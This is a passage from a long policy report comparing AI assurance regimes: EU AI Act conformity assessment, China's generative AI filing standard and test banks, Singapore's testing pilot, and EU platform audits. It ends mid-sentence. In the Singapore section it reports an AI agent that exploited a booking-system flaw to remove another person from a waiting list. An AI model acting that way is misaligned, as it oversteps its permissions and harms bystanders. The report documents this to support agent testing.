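For AI in regulated products, Article 43 requires the provider to follow the procedure in the law covering that product. Most of these laws draw on eight standard procedures called modules, while medical devices have their own versions. Jacobs and colleagues worked out which modules are available for each type of product. The table gives the basic forms of the modules.

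| Module | Who checks what | Does a notified body audit the maker's quality system? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The maker checks its own design and production | No |
| B | A notified body examines the design or a specimen, called the type | No |
| C, after B | The maker checks that its products match the type | No |
| D, after B | A notified body monitors how the maker controls production | Yes, for production |
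| E, after B | A notified body monitors how the maker inspects finished products | Yes, for final inspection |
| F, after B | A notified body checks the products against the type | No |
| G | A notified body checks each individual product | No |
| H | A notified body monitors how the maker controls design, production and testing | Yes |

Module H1, a variant of module H, adds an examination of the design. It is the module closest to the review in Annex VII of the AI Act.

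Suppose a manufacturer builds an industrial saw with a camera that stops the blade when a hand comes too close, and the camera's software keeps learning in use. The manufacturer counts as the provider of the AI system. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, so the software meets both conditions for high-risk status. The manufacturer can choose modules B and C together, module G or module H, and the 2024 Act adds the AI requirements to whichever assessment it chooses. As in a biometric review, the notified body gets access to the data and, as a last resort, to the model.

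If the manufacturer had trained the software once and then frozen it, that rule in the Machinery Regulation would not have applied. The software would then have been high-risk only if the saw needed a notified body for some other reason, even though a frozen model can also fail to recognise a hand.

The saw example shows how the 2024 law was meant to work, but the 2026 amendment has since removed machinery from this procedure, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law. The procedure never covered cars, and the Act leaves their AI requirements to future changes in vehicle law.

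### The CE mark, the register and later changes

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It must keep the declaration for ten years. The provider then adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software. On a CV-ranking program, the mark means only that the provider assessed the program and found that it conforms, without approval from an outside body.

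Providers must also register most listed systems in an EU database, which the public can search except for a closed section on policing, migration and border control. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Providers must register even the systems they consider exempt. A similar rule would have helped the researchers in New York, who could not tell whether a missing audit report was lawful or a violation. But among deployers only public bodies must register, so a job applicant still could not look up which private employers use a particular program.

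A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If the provider of the CV-ranking program adds a function that recommends whom to dismiss, it has to repeat the assessment because it has changed the program's purpose. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, except that the FDA reviews a maker's plan before authorising it, while a provider under internal control approves its own.

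National authorities can demand the documentation later and order a system off the market. A provider that breaks its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This maximum is far above the penalties in New York, though smaller companies face lower limits.

### Who should assess, and who pays them

Internal control covers many of the uses in which a wrong decision most damages a person's rights. A benefits office can deny someone an income based on the output of software that nobody outside the provider has examined. The provider has a conflict of interest because it wants to sell the system it is assessing, much as Canadian departments have a conflict when they score their own projects. Jacobs and colleagues add that internal control requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, without the periodic audits required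 by Annex VII.

Defenders of the design can answer that outside assessment achieves little if the assessors don't yet know how to judge risks to rights. The pymetrics auditors, for example, did not feel able to judge whether its games were relevant to a job. Self-assessment also leaves a file that an authority can inspect, and the fines are large enough to matter. This defence depends on authorities inspecting the files, and New York's experience is discouraging, since the city's department missed most of the problems that the State Comptroller found.

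According to Jacobs and colleagues, legal scholars have also criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to notified bodies, which are private and have contracts with the providers they assess. A provider chooses and pays its notified body, so a strict assessor may lose business to a lenient one.

To limit this risk, the Act requires notified bodies to be competent and independent of the provider before a member state can appoint them, and bars them from selling consultancy that could compromise their judgement. A provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. Accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its competence. Jacobs and colleagues compared the accreditation standards with the work notified bodies must do, and found that the standards generally ensure assessors can judge both a company's organisation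 and its AI system. All four researchers work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, so they are assessing their own profession, though they write in their own names. Under these rules, the provider still pays the notified body. A public regulator such as the FDA avoids that problem, but it needs enough expert staff to review every application.

### Value judgements in technical standards

The Act says little about thresholds, so much depends on the harmonised standards. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write them. An engineer can help decide how to measure whether a data set is "sufficiently representative", but deciding how much unequal treatment of applicants to tolerate is a political question. As with COMPAS, the drafters may have to choose between measures of fairness. Jacobs and colleagues say it is still contested whether technical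 requirements can express fundamental rights at all, and whether the process of writing them is transparent and democratic enough. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened a case in 2025 on how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness when it adopts AI standards.

Standards are less voluntary in practice than their defenders usually suggest. A face recognition company that departs from the standard loses the right to assess itself, and any other provider that does so loses the presumption of conformity and has to prove compliance in its own way. Most providers will probably follow the standard, including whatever its drafters decided about fairness. Defenders also point out that elected legislators have already set the requirements. There are real safeguards too, since the Commission decides whether to cite a standard in the Official Journal,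 can restrict the parts it considers inadequate, and can write common specifications instead. Thresholds fixed in the law itself would also be hard to update.

### Jacobs and colleagues on borrowed procedures

Jacobs and colleagues direct their main criticism at the Commission's decision to use existing procedures for AI in products. Under the New Legislative Framework, legislators are supposed to choose an assessment procedure that suits the type of product and its hazards. For AI in products, the AI Act instead adopts choices that other legislators made, in most cases without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this leads to mistakes in deciding which systems are high-risk and in assessing them.

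The classification problem arises because AI in a product counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if the product already needs a third-party assessment. Some products are simple enough that the law lets their makers assess them alone. Adding an AI safety component that can fail unpredictably may make such a product much more dangerous, but its legal class stays the same and the Act's requirements do not apply. One of the Act's recitals warns that machines and medical devices containing AI may pose dangers that product law does not address. Machinery law partly closed this gap with its rule on evolving safety components, and Jacobs and colleagues note that medical device law has similar arrangements, but most other product laws have nothing comparable.

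Some exceptions in product law make the gap wider. EU law puts software in the highest-risk class of medical device if doctors use it for decisions that could cause death or irreversible harm. But custom-made devices of any class need no third-party assessment unless they are high-risk implants. AI in custom-made diagnostic software can therefore avoid high-risk status under the AI Act. Its provider then avoids both outside review and the Act's rules on data, documentation and human oversight. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this, and call for an urgent correction.

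Jacobs and colleagues argue that AI in toys can be high-risk even when the toymaker follows harmonised standards and so does not need a notified body. On a literal reading of the AI Act, such AI is never high-risk. But Article 43 lets makers of high-risk products skip the notified body only if they also follow standards that cover the AI requirements, and this condition would be pointless if such products could not be high-risk. The 2026 amendment supports their interpretation, since it separates high-risk status from the choice of procedure.

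The second half of their argument concerns what the notified body examines. Under modules B and C, it examines the saw's design or a specimen, and the manufacturer then checks that later saws match. That works for a blade guard, which doesn't change after the test. But software that keeps learning may get worse at recognising hands in gloves, and even a fixed model may react unpredictably to something the testers never showed it. A single inspection reveals little about either problem. The assessor needs to know whether the manufacturer notices and corrects such failures, and can find out only by auditing its quality management system and returning later. Annex VII requires both, but for products the 2024 Act applied only the annex's provisions on documentation, data and tests. The manufacturer was still legally required to run a quality management system, but under modules B and C, F or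 G no outsider had to audit it.

Their reading of the 2024 text on this point is hard to dispute, but a study of legal texts cannot show how many products the gaps would affect. The Commission had reached a similar view on quality management and proposed in late 2025 to make the audits compulsory. Jacobs and colleagues objected that the same proposal dropped the technical checks, so a maker using module H might have its organisation audited without anyone testing its AI.

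The journal accepted the paper in March 2026, four months before legislators adopted the amendment, so the paper describes an earlier version of the law. The final text in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the quality management assessment and keeps the technical checks, which addresses this part of the paper's criticism. The amendment did not change the rule that ties high-risk status to third-party assessment, so custom-made diagnostic software can still fall outside the Act's requirements.

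## 2022 to 2026: China requires filings while Singapore tries voluntary testing

Unlike the EU AI Act, China's standard for chatbots and other generative AI sets numerical pass marks. For example, at least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of forbidden content. Companies that offer such services to the Chinese public must also file them with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In Singapore, testing is voluntary and there is no pass mark, but the government has introduced companies that use generative AI to firms that specialise in testing it.

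### Two filings for a Chinese chatbot

China has regulated one kind of AI at a time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022, on "deep synthesis" (media that AI has made or altered) from January 2023, and on generative AI from August 2023.

The 2022 rules apply to any entity that uses recommendation algorithms to provide internet information services, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. They also created a registry of algorithms. Under Article 24, a provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file within ten working days of launch. The filing must include the provider's name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report on the algorithm.

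The 2023 rules added a security assessment and a second filing for generative AI. Yin, Deng and colleagues call the result "dual filing" (*Cybersecurity 2026*). Providers file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with its provincial office. A video app that only recommends clips needs the algorithm filing, and it needs both if it adds a chatbot.

A company that wants to offer a chatbot using a model it trained itself must first decide whether the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", which would require it to file. If so, the company assesses its training data, model and safety measures, and files through the local CAC office. The national CAC then completes the filing and announces it. The company must show the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page. If the chatbot uses someone else's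 filed model, the local office registers the product without a national filing, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Newer rules for AI companions, services that imitate human conversation and affection, add a second check. The provider must assess safety and report to the provincial office before launch, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

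### The standard behind the assessment

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first detailed criteria in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, these gave companies a clear standard for the assessment that the 2023 rules require. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a fuller national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it, as did Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which sell the kind of service it covers.

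The standard lists 31 kinds of risk:

- Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography, and spreading false and harmful information.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets.
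- Seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy, reputation and health.
- Two apply to sensitive services such as medical or financial information, where grossly inaccurate or useless answers count as a risk too.

The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 on each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the provider chooses the topics of the remaining 870.

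A company also needs two banks of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions that the model must refuse to answer and one of questions that it must answer. The second bank covers subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything to do with politics.

Training data gets its own checks. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the provider samples it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", it may not use the source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit, then filters everything that remains. The main numerical tests are:

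| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main question bank, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Answers to the main question bank, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
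| Filtered training data, judged by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, judged by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |

Suppose reviewers read a chatbot's answers to 1,000 questions and find forbidden content in 80, a pass rate of 92%. Software checks another 1,000 answers and flags 95, a pass rate of 90.5%. The chatbot refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), but also 18 of the 300 it should answer (6%). It passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, so its output does not comply, because the standard requires every result to be satisfactory. The company has to reduce the chatbot's refusals of questions it should answer and make sure it still refuses at least 285 of the 300 it should refuse.

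The 90% mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can meet it while failing every question on one risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gave a forbidden answer to all 25 and acceptable answers to the rest would still score 97.5%. Pooled hiring audits in New York had the same weakness.

### Over a thousand filings and no published scores

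The number of filed services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). Another 446 in 2025 brought the total to 748 (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, and local offices had registered a further 955 products built on filed models, according to the CAC's regular notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The latest additions include three services that run on mobile phones and one human-like service.

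The notice omits pass rates and the number of services the regulator turned away. The standard does not require providers to disclose test results to users. The public can check that a chatbot has a filing number, but not whether it scored 91% or 99%, or which of the 31 risks it handled badly.

The regime controls content well beyond the test. The standard calls for providers to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly, employ staff to monitor the service, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy requests. Political risks require the most keywords, at least 200 each, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination. Every filed provider must address the same list of risks, so the political limits apply across the market regardless of each company's preferences.

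The standard also has some value as safety testing, though the case for this is weaker. It requires consent for personal information in training data, checks for hidden backdoors in the model, and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training, ideally within four clicks. Few schemes described so far examine training data this closely. But the standard's list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly include helping users build weapons or break into computers, or AI agents exceeding their instructions, although the items on terrorism and national security could cover some of this. Providers that write their own test questions can also make them easy, but the standard offers its test methods to regulators and outside testers too, and they could use harder questions.

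Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models often. The standard calls for providers to repeat their own assessment after an important update, but the results are not published, so outsiders cannot tell how often providers do this.

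### AI Verify and the Singapore pilot

In 2022, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital industry, introduced AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit that companies can use to assess their own AI systems. For the process checks, a company provides documents showing, for example, who is accountable for the system and how people oversee it. For the technical tests, it runs software that measures properties such as fairness and robustness. The provider of a CV-ranking program would use the process checks to record who can overrule a ranking, and the technical tests to compare the results for men and women. AI Verify reports the results but sets no pass mark. Its eleven principles also guide Singapore's later testing schemes, and IMDA has mapped them to other frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 (Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox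 to test AI responsibly*).

Generative AI is harder to test this way, because a summary or an email has no single correct version. In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to find out how specialists would test it. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI worked with 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places, including France, Taiwan and the United States.

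Each application had to be in use or on its way there, and the tester had to come from outside the company. The pilot covered only technical tests, and these had to examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it. Twelve of the 17 applications were for a company's own staff and five were for customers or the public. Five of the pairings give an idea of the range:

| Deployer | Application | Tester | What the tester measured |
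|---|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview | Screening of job candidates | Fairly | Impact ratios by sex, by race and by both together |
| Standard Chartered | Draft emails to wealth management clients | PwC | Invented or contradictory statements, and how much drafts from the same input varied |
| Changi Airport | Public chatbot | PRISM Eval and Guardrails AI | Harmful content, invented answers and needless refusals |
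| Tookitaki | Anti-money-laundering assistant | Resaro | Whether names, dates and amounts were present and correct |
| Synapxe | Public health chatbot | AIDX | How well the chatbot blocked requests outside its policy |

MIND Interview was tested with the measure that New York's Local Law 144 prescribes. The airport's testers counted needless refusals, as under China's standard, but defined them as refusals to answer questions that this chatbot was supposed to answer.

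### Choosing what to measure

The testers found it easier to run tests than to decide which ones to run. Most deployers worried about inaccurate answers. Their next most common concerns were breaking their own industry's rules and unsafe content. Even a standard measure could mean two different things. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports everything in a summary, or only that the source does not contradict it. If a medical report mentions two polyps with no information on whether they are harmless, a summary that calls them "two harmless polyps" fails on the first definition but passes on the second.

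Average scores also caused problems. A general score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, but in a colonoscopy report a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless. Changi General Hospital had an application that summarised such reports and recommended when patients should come back. Its tester, SoftServe, added two checks on the intermediate steps rather than only comparing the final text with a doctor's version. One compared the facts the model had extracted with the correct facts. The other ran those facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what it recommended. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault must lie in the step that produces the recommendation. Tests like these require access inside the application, and four of the 17 projects struggled to get enough.

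### Finding realistic test data

Thirteen of the 17 projects had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Ready-made benchmarks were of little use for an application that answers from a company's own documents. The hospital had old patient records, but somebody had to annotate them before software could use them for testing. Other testers invented data. Guardrails AI made up different kinds of airport visitor and had a language model write many questions for them. To test a chatbot in Malaysia, AIDX wrote attacks that played on the country's religious and racial sensitivities.

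Most testers used only a few hundred cases. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in every 100 questions, 300 random questions have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. If it does so for one in every 1,000, the chance falls to 26%. Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, wrote in the pilot report that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. It actually takes about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance. The higher number strengthens the firm's conclusion that brute force is impractical, which is why testers aim their questions where they expect trouble.

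### Using models as judges

People cannot read tens of thousands of answers, so most of the testers had another language model grade them, using instructions and sometimes a correct answer for comparison. PwC, which builds such tools, wrote in the same report that the grades depend heavily on how the instructions are worded and that the grader's reasoning is hard to check. It added that the grader may favour answers from models in its own family, although PwC had not seen this in its own work.

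Most testers therefore had experts grade a sample and compared their grades with the model's. Overall agreement can be misleading. If an expert rejects 10 of 100 answers and the model approves all 100, they agree on 90% even though the model caught none of the bad answers. The testing firm Ragas advised experts to write down the reason for each verdict so that the reasons could be added to the grader's instructions. When the right answer was a date or an amount, simple rules were enough to check it without a second model.

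The pilot does not show how good the applications were. IMDA and the Foundation did not ask to see the test results, and the companies had volunteered.

### From pairing to accreditation

In July 2025 the two bodies made the pilot a permanent scheme, described in *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Tests last up to three months and end in a published case study. Participants do not get regulatory approval and, unlike the regulator-run test environments planned in the EU, the scheme does not provide a place to run the tests. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Among the 13 newest pairs, the applications included an AI agent for hiring, a chatbot that offers emotional support to children, and one that advises junior doctors at Changi General Hospital on diagnosis and doses.

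IMDA meanwhile turned the lessons into written guidance. In January 2026 it published a starter kit for applications built on language models, with methods for testing five risks and advice on "what scores are good enough". In October it added a kit for AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports a case that shows why agents need different tests. An agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A test of the outcome alone could have counted that as a success. In the new kit, IMDA tells testers to check the agent's logs for which tools it used, what information it saw and whether it stayed within its permissions.

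On the same day, IMDA named the first five firms that the Foundation had accredited to test AI: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the 2025 pilot. The Foundation examines a firm's technical skill, track record, capacity and finances. Accreditation lasts one year and covers only specific kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

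AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that a test by an accredited firm does not guarantee that a system is safe and does not cover later changes to the system. The programme is less independent of the firms it accredits than the national accreditation bodies in the EU are. The Foundation offers to introduce accredited firms to customers and expects the firms to commit to doing business in Singapore. It charges no fees, so it does not profit directly from lenient decisions, but it is trying to grow the industry whose competence it judges.

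### Compulsion, publication and consequence

China requires a filing from any service that meets its broad definition, including services from companies that would never volunteer for a test. Singapore's scheme covers only companies that volunteer, but its testers can fit the test to the application. China's question banks mostly test for forbidden content, so they would do little to reveal that a hospital's software had miscounted polyps.

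China publishes which services have completed the filing, and Singapore publishes how the testers worked, but neither publishes scores. A Chinese provider has to satisfy the regulator to get its filing number. New York's law, by contrast, requires publication but sets no pass mark. A company in Singapore that gets a bad result can fix the application, stop using it or ignore the result, without having to tell the government. That privacy probably helped persuade banks and hospitals to agree to testing, but it means customers learn little about how well the products they use did.

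South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, falls between the Chinese and Singaporean approaches. Under Article 30, companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for example in health care or hiring, should try to have it verified or certified beforehand. They can sell it without this step, but public bodies that use high-impact AI are supposed to give priority to verified or certified products. The companies are legally required to manage risks, ensure human oversight and document their safety measures.

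## 2023 to 2026: large online platforms face yearly independent audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The audit requirement, in Article 37, applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Because the reports are public, outsiders learn more about individual products than they do in China or Singapore, where the scores stay private.

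The European Commission decides which services qualify. Its list includes products of Meta, Google, TikTok, AliExpress, Booking.com and Pornhub (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In August 2026 it added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine. These three have until the end of December to comply (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Their first audit reports are due about a year later.

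The auditor checks a long list of duties. Several concern recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products a user sees, and advertising:

- Articles 27 and 38: the platform must explain the main parameters of its recommender system, let users switch between any options it offers, and include at least one option that does not use profiling.
- Articles 26 and 28: it may not target advertisements by profiling people on sensitive data such as health or religion, or show profiled advertisements to users it is reasonably certain are minors.
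- Article 39: it must keep a public archive of its advertisements.
- Articles 34 and 35: it must assess every year what "systemic risks" its service creates, for example to elections, children or fundamental rights, and take measures to reduce them.

### Who may audit, and with what access

Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bars a firm from auditing a platform if it sells the platform related non-audit services in the year before or after the audit. The fee may not depend on the result, and a firm may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row. No accreditation body approves the auditors. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which contains the detailed audit rules, the platform itself checks that a firm is independent and competent before hiring it.

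On paper, auditors have far better access than the outsiders and hired firms described so far. The platform must give them access to its data, documents, IT systems, test environments, staff and premises, and must not interfere with their choice of methods. It must also hand over the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance.

### How an auditor reaches an opinion

The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence. Under the weaker standard of limited assurance, an auditor does less work and reports only that nothing it saw suggests a breach. The audit firm Forvis Mazars asked the Commission to accept limited assurance in the first year, because platforms and auditors did not yet share an understanding of the criteria. Deloitte noted that the final rules kept reasonable assurance.

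Before testing, the auditor sets a materiality threshold, the level of error beyond which its conclusion would change. According to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), Facebook defines "timely" handling of a user's complaint as handling it within 72 hours. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold at 5% and samples 200 complaints. Facebook passes if 6 of them (3%) took longer than 72 hours, but fails if 16 (8%) did.

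The auditor can test the platform's controls or the algorithm itself. For the option to get recommendations without profiling, a test of controls might check whether engineers need approval to change the relevant code, and whether they got it for a sample of past changes. To test the algorithm, the auditor would switch profiling off and see whether the recommendations still follow the user's past behaviour. The Commission requires tests of controls for every duty, plus an analysis of the evidence on compliance. It requires tests of the algorithm only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary.

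The auditor gives each duty a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Comments can suggest improvements or question the platform's benchmark. An auditor who thinks Facebook's 72-hour benchmark is too generous can therefore say so and still pass Facebook for meeting it. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

Unless the opinion is positive, the platform has a month to adopt an implementation report, which sets out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it will not. Forvis Mazars pointed out that the rules do not specify whether anyone should audit that report.

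### EY audits YouTube's recommendations

Google hired the accounting firm EY to audit whether YouTube had complied with its legal duties from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. EY's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) begins with a statement by Google's management that YouTube had complied, apart from some listed exceptions. The management also takes responsibility for interpreting the law and setting the benchmarks.

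Under Article 27, YouTube has to tell users the main parameters behind its recommendations and let them change their options. EY compared the recommender's documentation and code with YouTube's public explanation and found that the main parameters matched. It also compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that a user's choices influence those parameters.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, count YouTube among the platforms that received positive conclusions, but object that EY did not measure how much the setting influenced recommendations. Recommendations also change for other reasons, such as new uploads. A tester could run pairs of automated accounts with the same viewing history, change the setting on one account in each pair, and compare the resulting difference in recommendations with the normal variation between identical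 accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* recommends simulating users this way.

EY's overall opinion on YouTube was negative because YouTube had breached other duties. EY also said it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". The positive conclusion therefore covers YouTube's explanation and settings, but not whether the recommender works well or safely.

Other auditors tested the same duty differently. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the option. Campaigners had complained that Meta's non-profiling option did not stay switched on, but Holznagel found no mention of this problem in EY's reports. At TikTok, KPMG wrote that the recommender had changed so often that it lacked the evidence to tell whether the options had worked throughout the period. According to Solarova and colleagues, TikTok received negative conclusions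 where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. The researchers read only the public versions of four reports, so the auditors may have done more than they published.

### The results since 2024

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, which the platforms published in late 2024. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

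| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

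In an earlier article, KPMG counted 18 negative reports in the first round, so the number of failures depends on how one classifies the opinions. By December 2025, Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published the reports due that year.

In 2025, platforms most often failed to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. On that duty, 43% of audit conclusions were negative. Auditors reached no negative conclusions on recommender systems that year. In 2024, between 13% and 25% of those conclusions had been negative, depending on the duty.

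Some of this improvement is probably real, but KPMG itself audits platforms and has an interest in showing that audits work. The percentages for individual duties also add up to 100, so they appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If one auditor finds a breach and the next declines to judge, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

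Wider comparisons support the complaint about inconsistency. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined all 19 first-round reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found that auditors of eight platforms documented one duty, the labelling of influencers' advertisements, in very different ways. KPMG found that many auditors in 2025 did not consistently say which kind of test they had used.

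Tech Policy Press was more favourable, calling the first round a step forward in accountability and transparency. The reports contain information that platforms had not published before. Holznagel learned from one report that Facebook starts to restrict people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content after seven violations in a year, and that the first penalty lasts 24 hours.

Some platforms had published their third-round reports by 1 December 2026. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. The guidelines give auditors a firmer criterion for at least one vague duty.

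### Auditors who will not interpret the law

The Act contains many words that need interpretation, such as "timely" and "frequently". EY's contract with Meta states that EY will not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook audit where EY challenged Meta's reading of the Act, and argues that such an audit measures compliance with the platform's version of the law.

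The Commission is partly to blame, since its rules tell auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. EY warns in its YouTube report that a different but equally acceptable benchmark could produce a materially different result. An accounting firm has good reason to be wary of interpreting a new law before any court has done so. But auditors can comment on a weak benchmark without deciding what the law means, and EY's report on Facebook shows little sign that the firm did this.

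Auditors also decline to judge duties that the Commission is already investigating. In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties for this reason, and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's. They explain that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. The European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms, recommends this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

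Holznagel finds no basis for these gaps in the Act. Under the Commission's rules, an auditor may explain why it could not reach reasonable assurance, but it should also test more when there are outside signs of trouble. An open investigation is such a sign, so declining to judge seems hard to defend unless the auditor has tried to gather evidence and failed.

### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did not follow the coalition's advice. It was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, although the Commission was investigating X over both. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, a coalition member, which reached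 no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

Albert calls this a sign of possible "audit capture", in which auditors depend too heavily on the companies they check. He concedes that the Act does not require platforms to keep the same auditor, and that other EU audit rules require periodic changes of auditor to protect independence. X may have had other reasons for its choice, but a platform can still replace a critical auditor after one year and keep a lenient one for ten.

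FTI has kept another client despite criticising it. In 2026 it found for the second year running that Pornhub did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub refuses to check all visitors' ages, arguing that the checks would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning. One such case does not remove auditors' financial incentive to go easy on clients. The Counter Extremism Project (2021), a campaign group, wanted to weaken that incentive by paying auditors from an industry-wide fund and changing them every few years.

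### Can an auditor judge a risk assessment?

Each platform assesses the risks it poses to society, and an auditor then reviews that assessment. The Commission's rules call for the auditor to check both whether the platform followed a documented procedure and whether it identified the right risks and dealt with them effectively. The audit includes a comparison of each risk before and after the platform took measures against it.

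Most auditors in the first round only checked procedure. EY examined how YouTube had scored the probability and severity of each risk, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned the scoring method. In its defence, EY says that assessing such risks is "inherently judgmental" and may miss new risks because it relies on known ones. There is no accepted measure of how much a recommender harms public debate, and no accepted threshold for how much harm is too much. In 2025, auditors assessing the duty to reduce risks reached a positive conclusion without comments in only 30% of cases. They reached a positive conclusion with comments in 43%, a negative one in 9% and no conclusion in 17%.

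FTI's audit of X shows that an auditor can find gaps in a risk assessment without such a threshold. Under its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had assessed only how the policy reduced risk. FTI objected that leaving the posts up could also create risk and that X should have assessed both effects, an objection that did not require measuring the harm. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) compare quantitative and qualitative methods that auditors could use for different risks.

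### What the Commission found

The Commission can use the audits as evidence, but it also has its own technical staff. In 2023 it launched the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency as part of its Joint Research Centre. The centre inspects and tests platforms' algorithms for investigations, advises on access to data, and studies the algorithms' long-term effects on society.

In several cases the Commission has acted on matters the auditors had left open:

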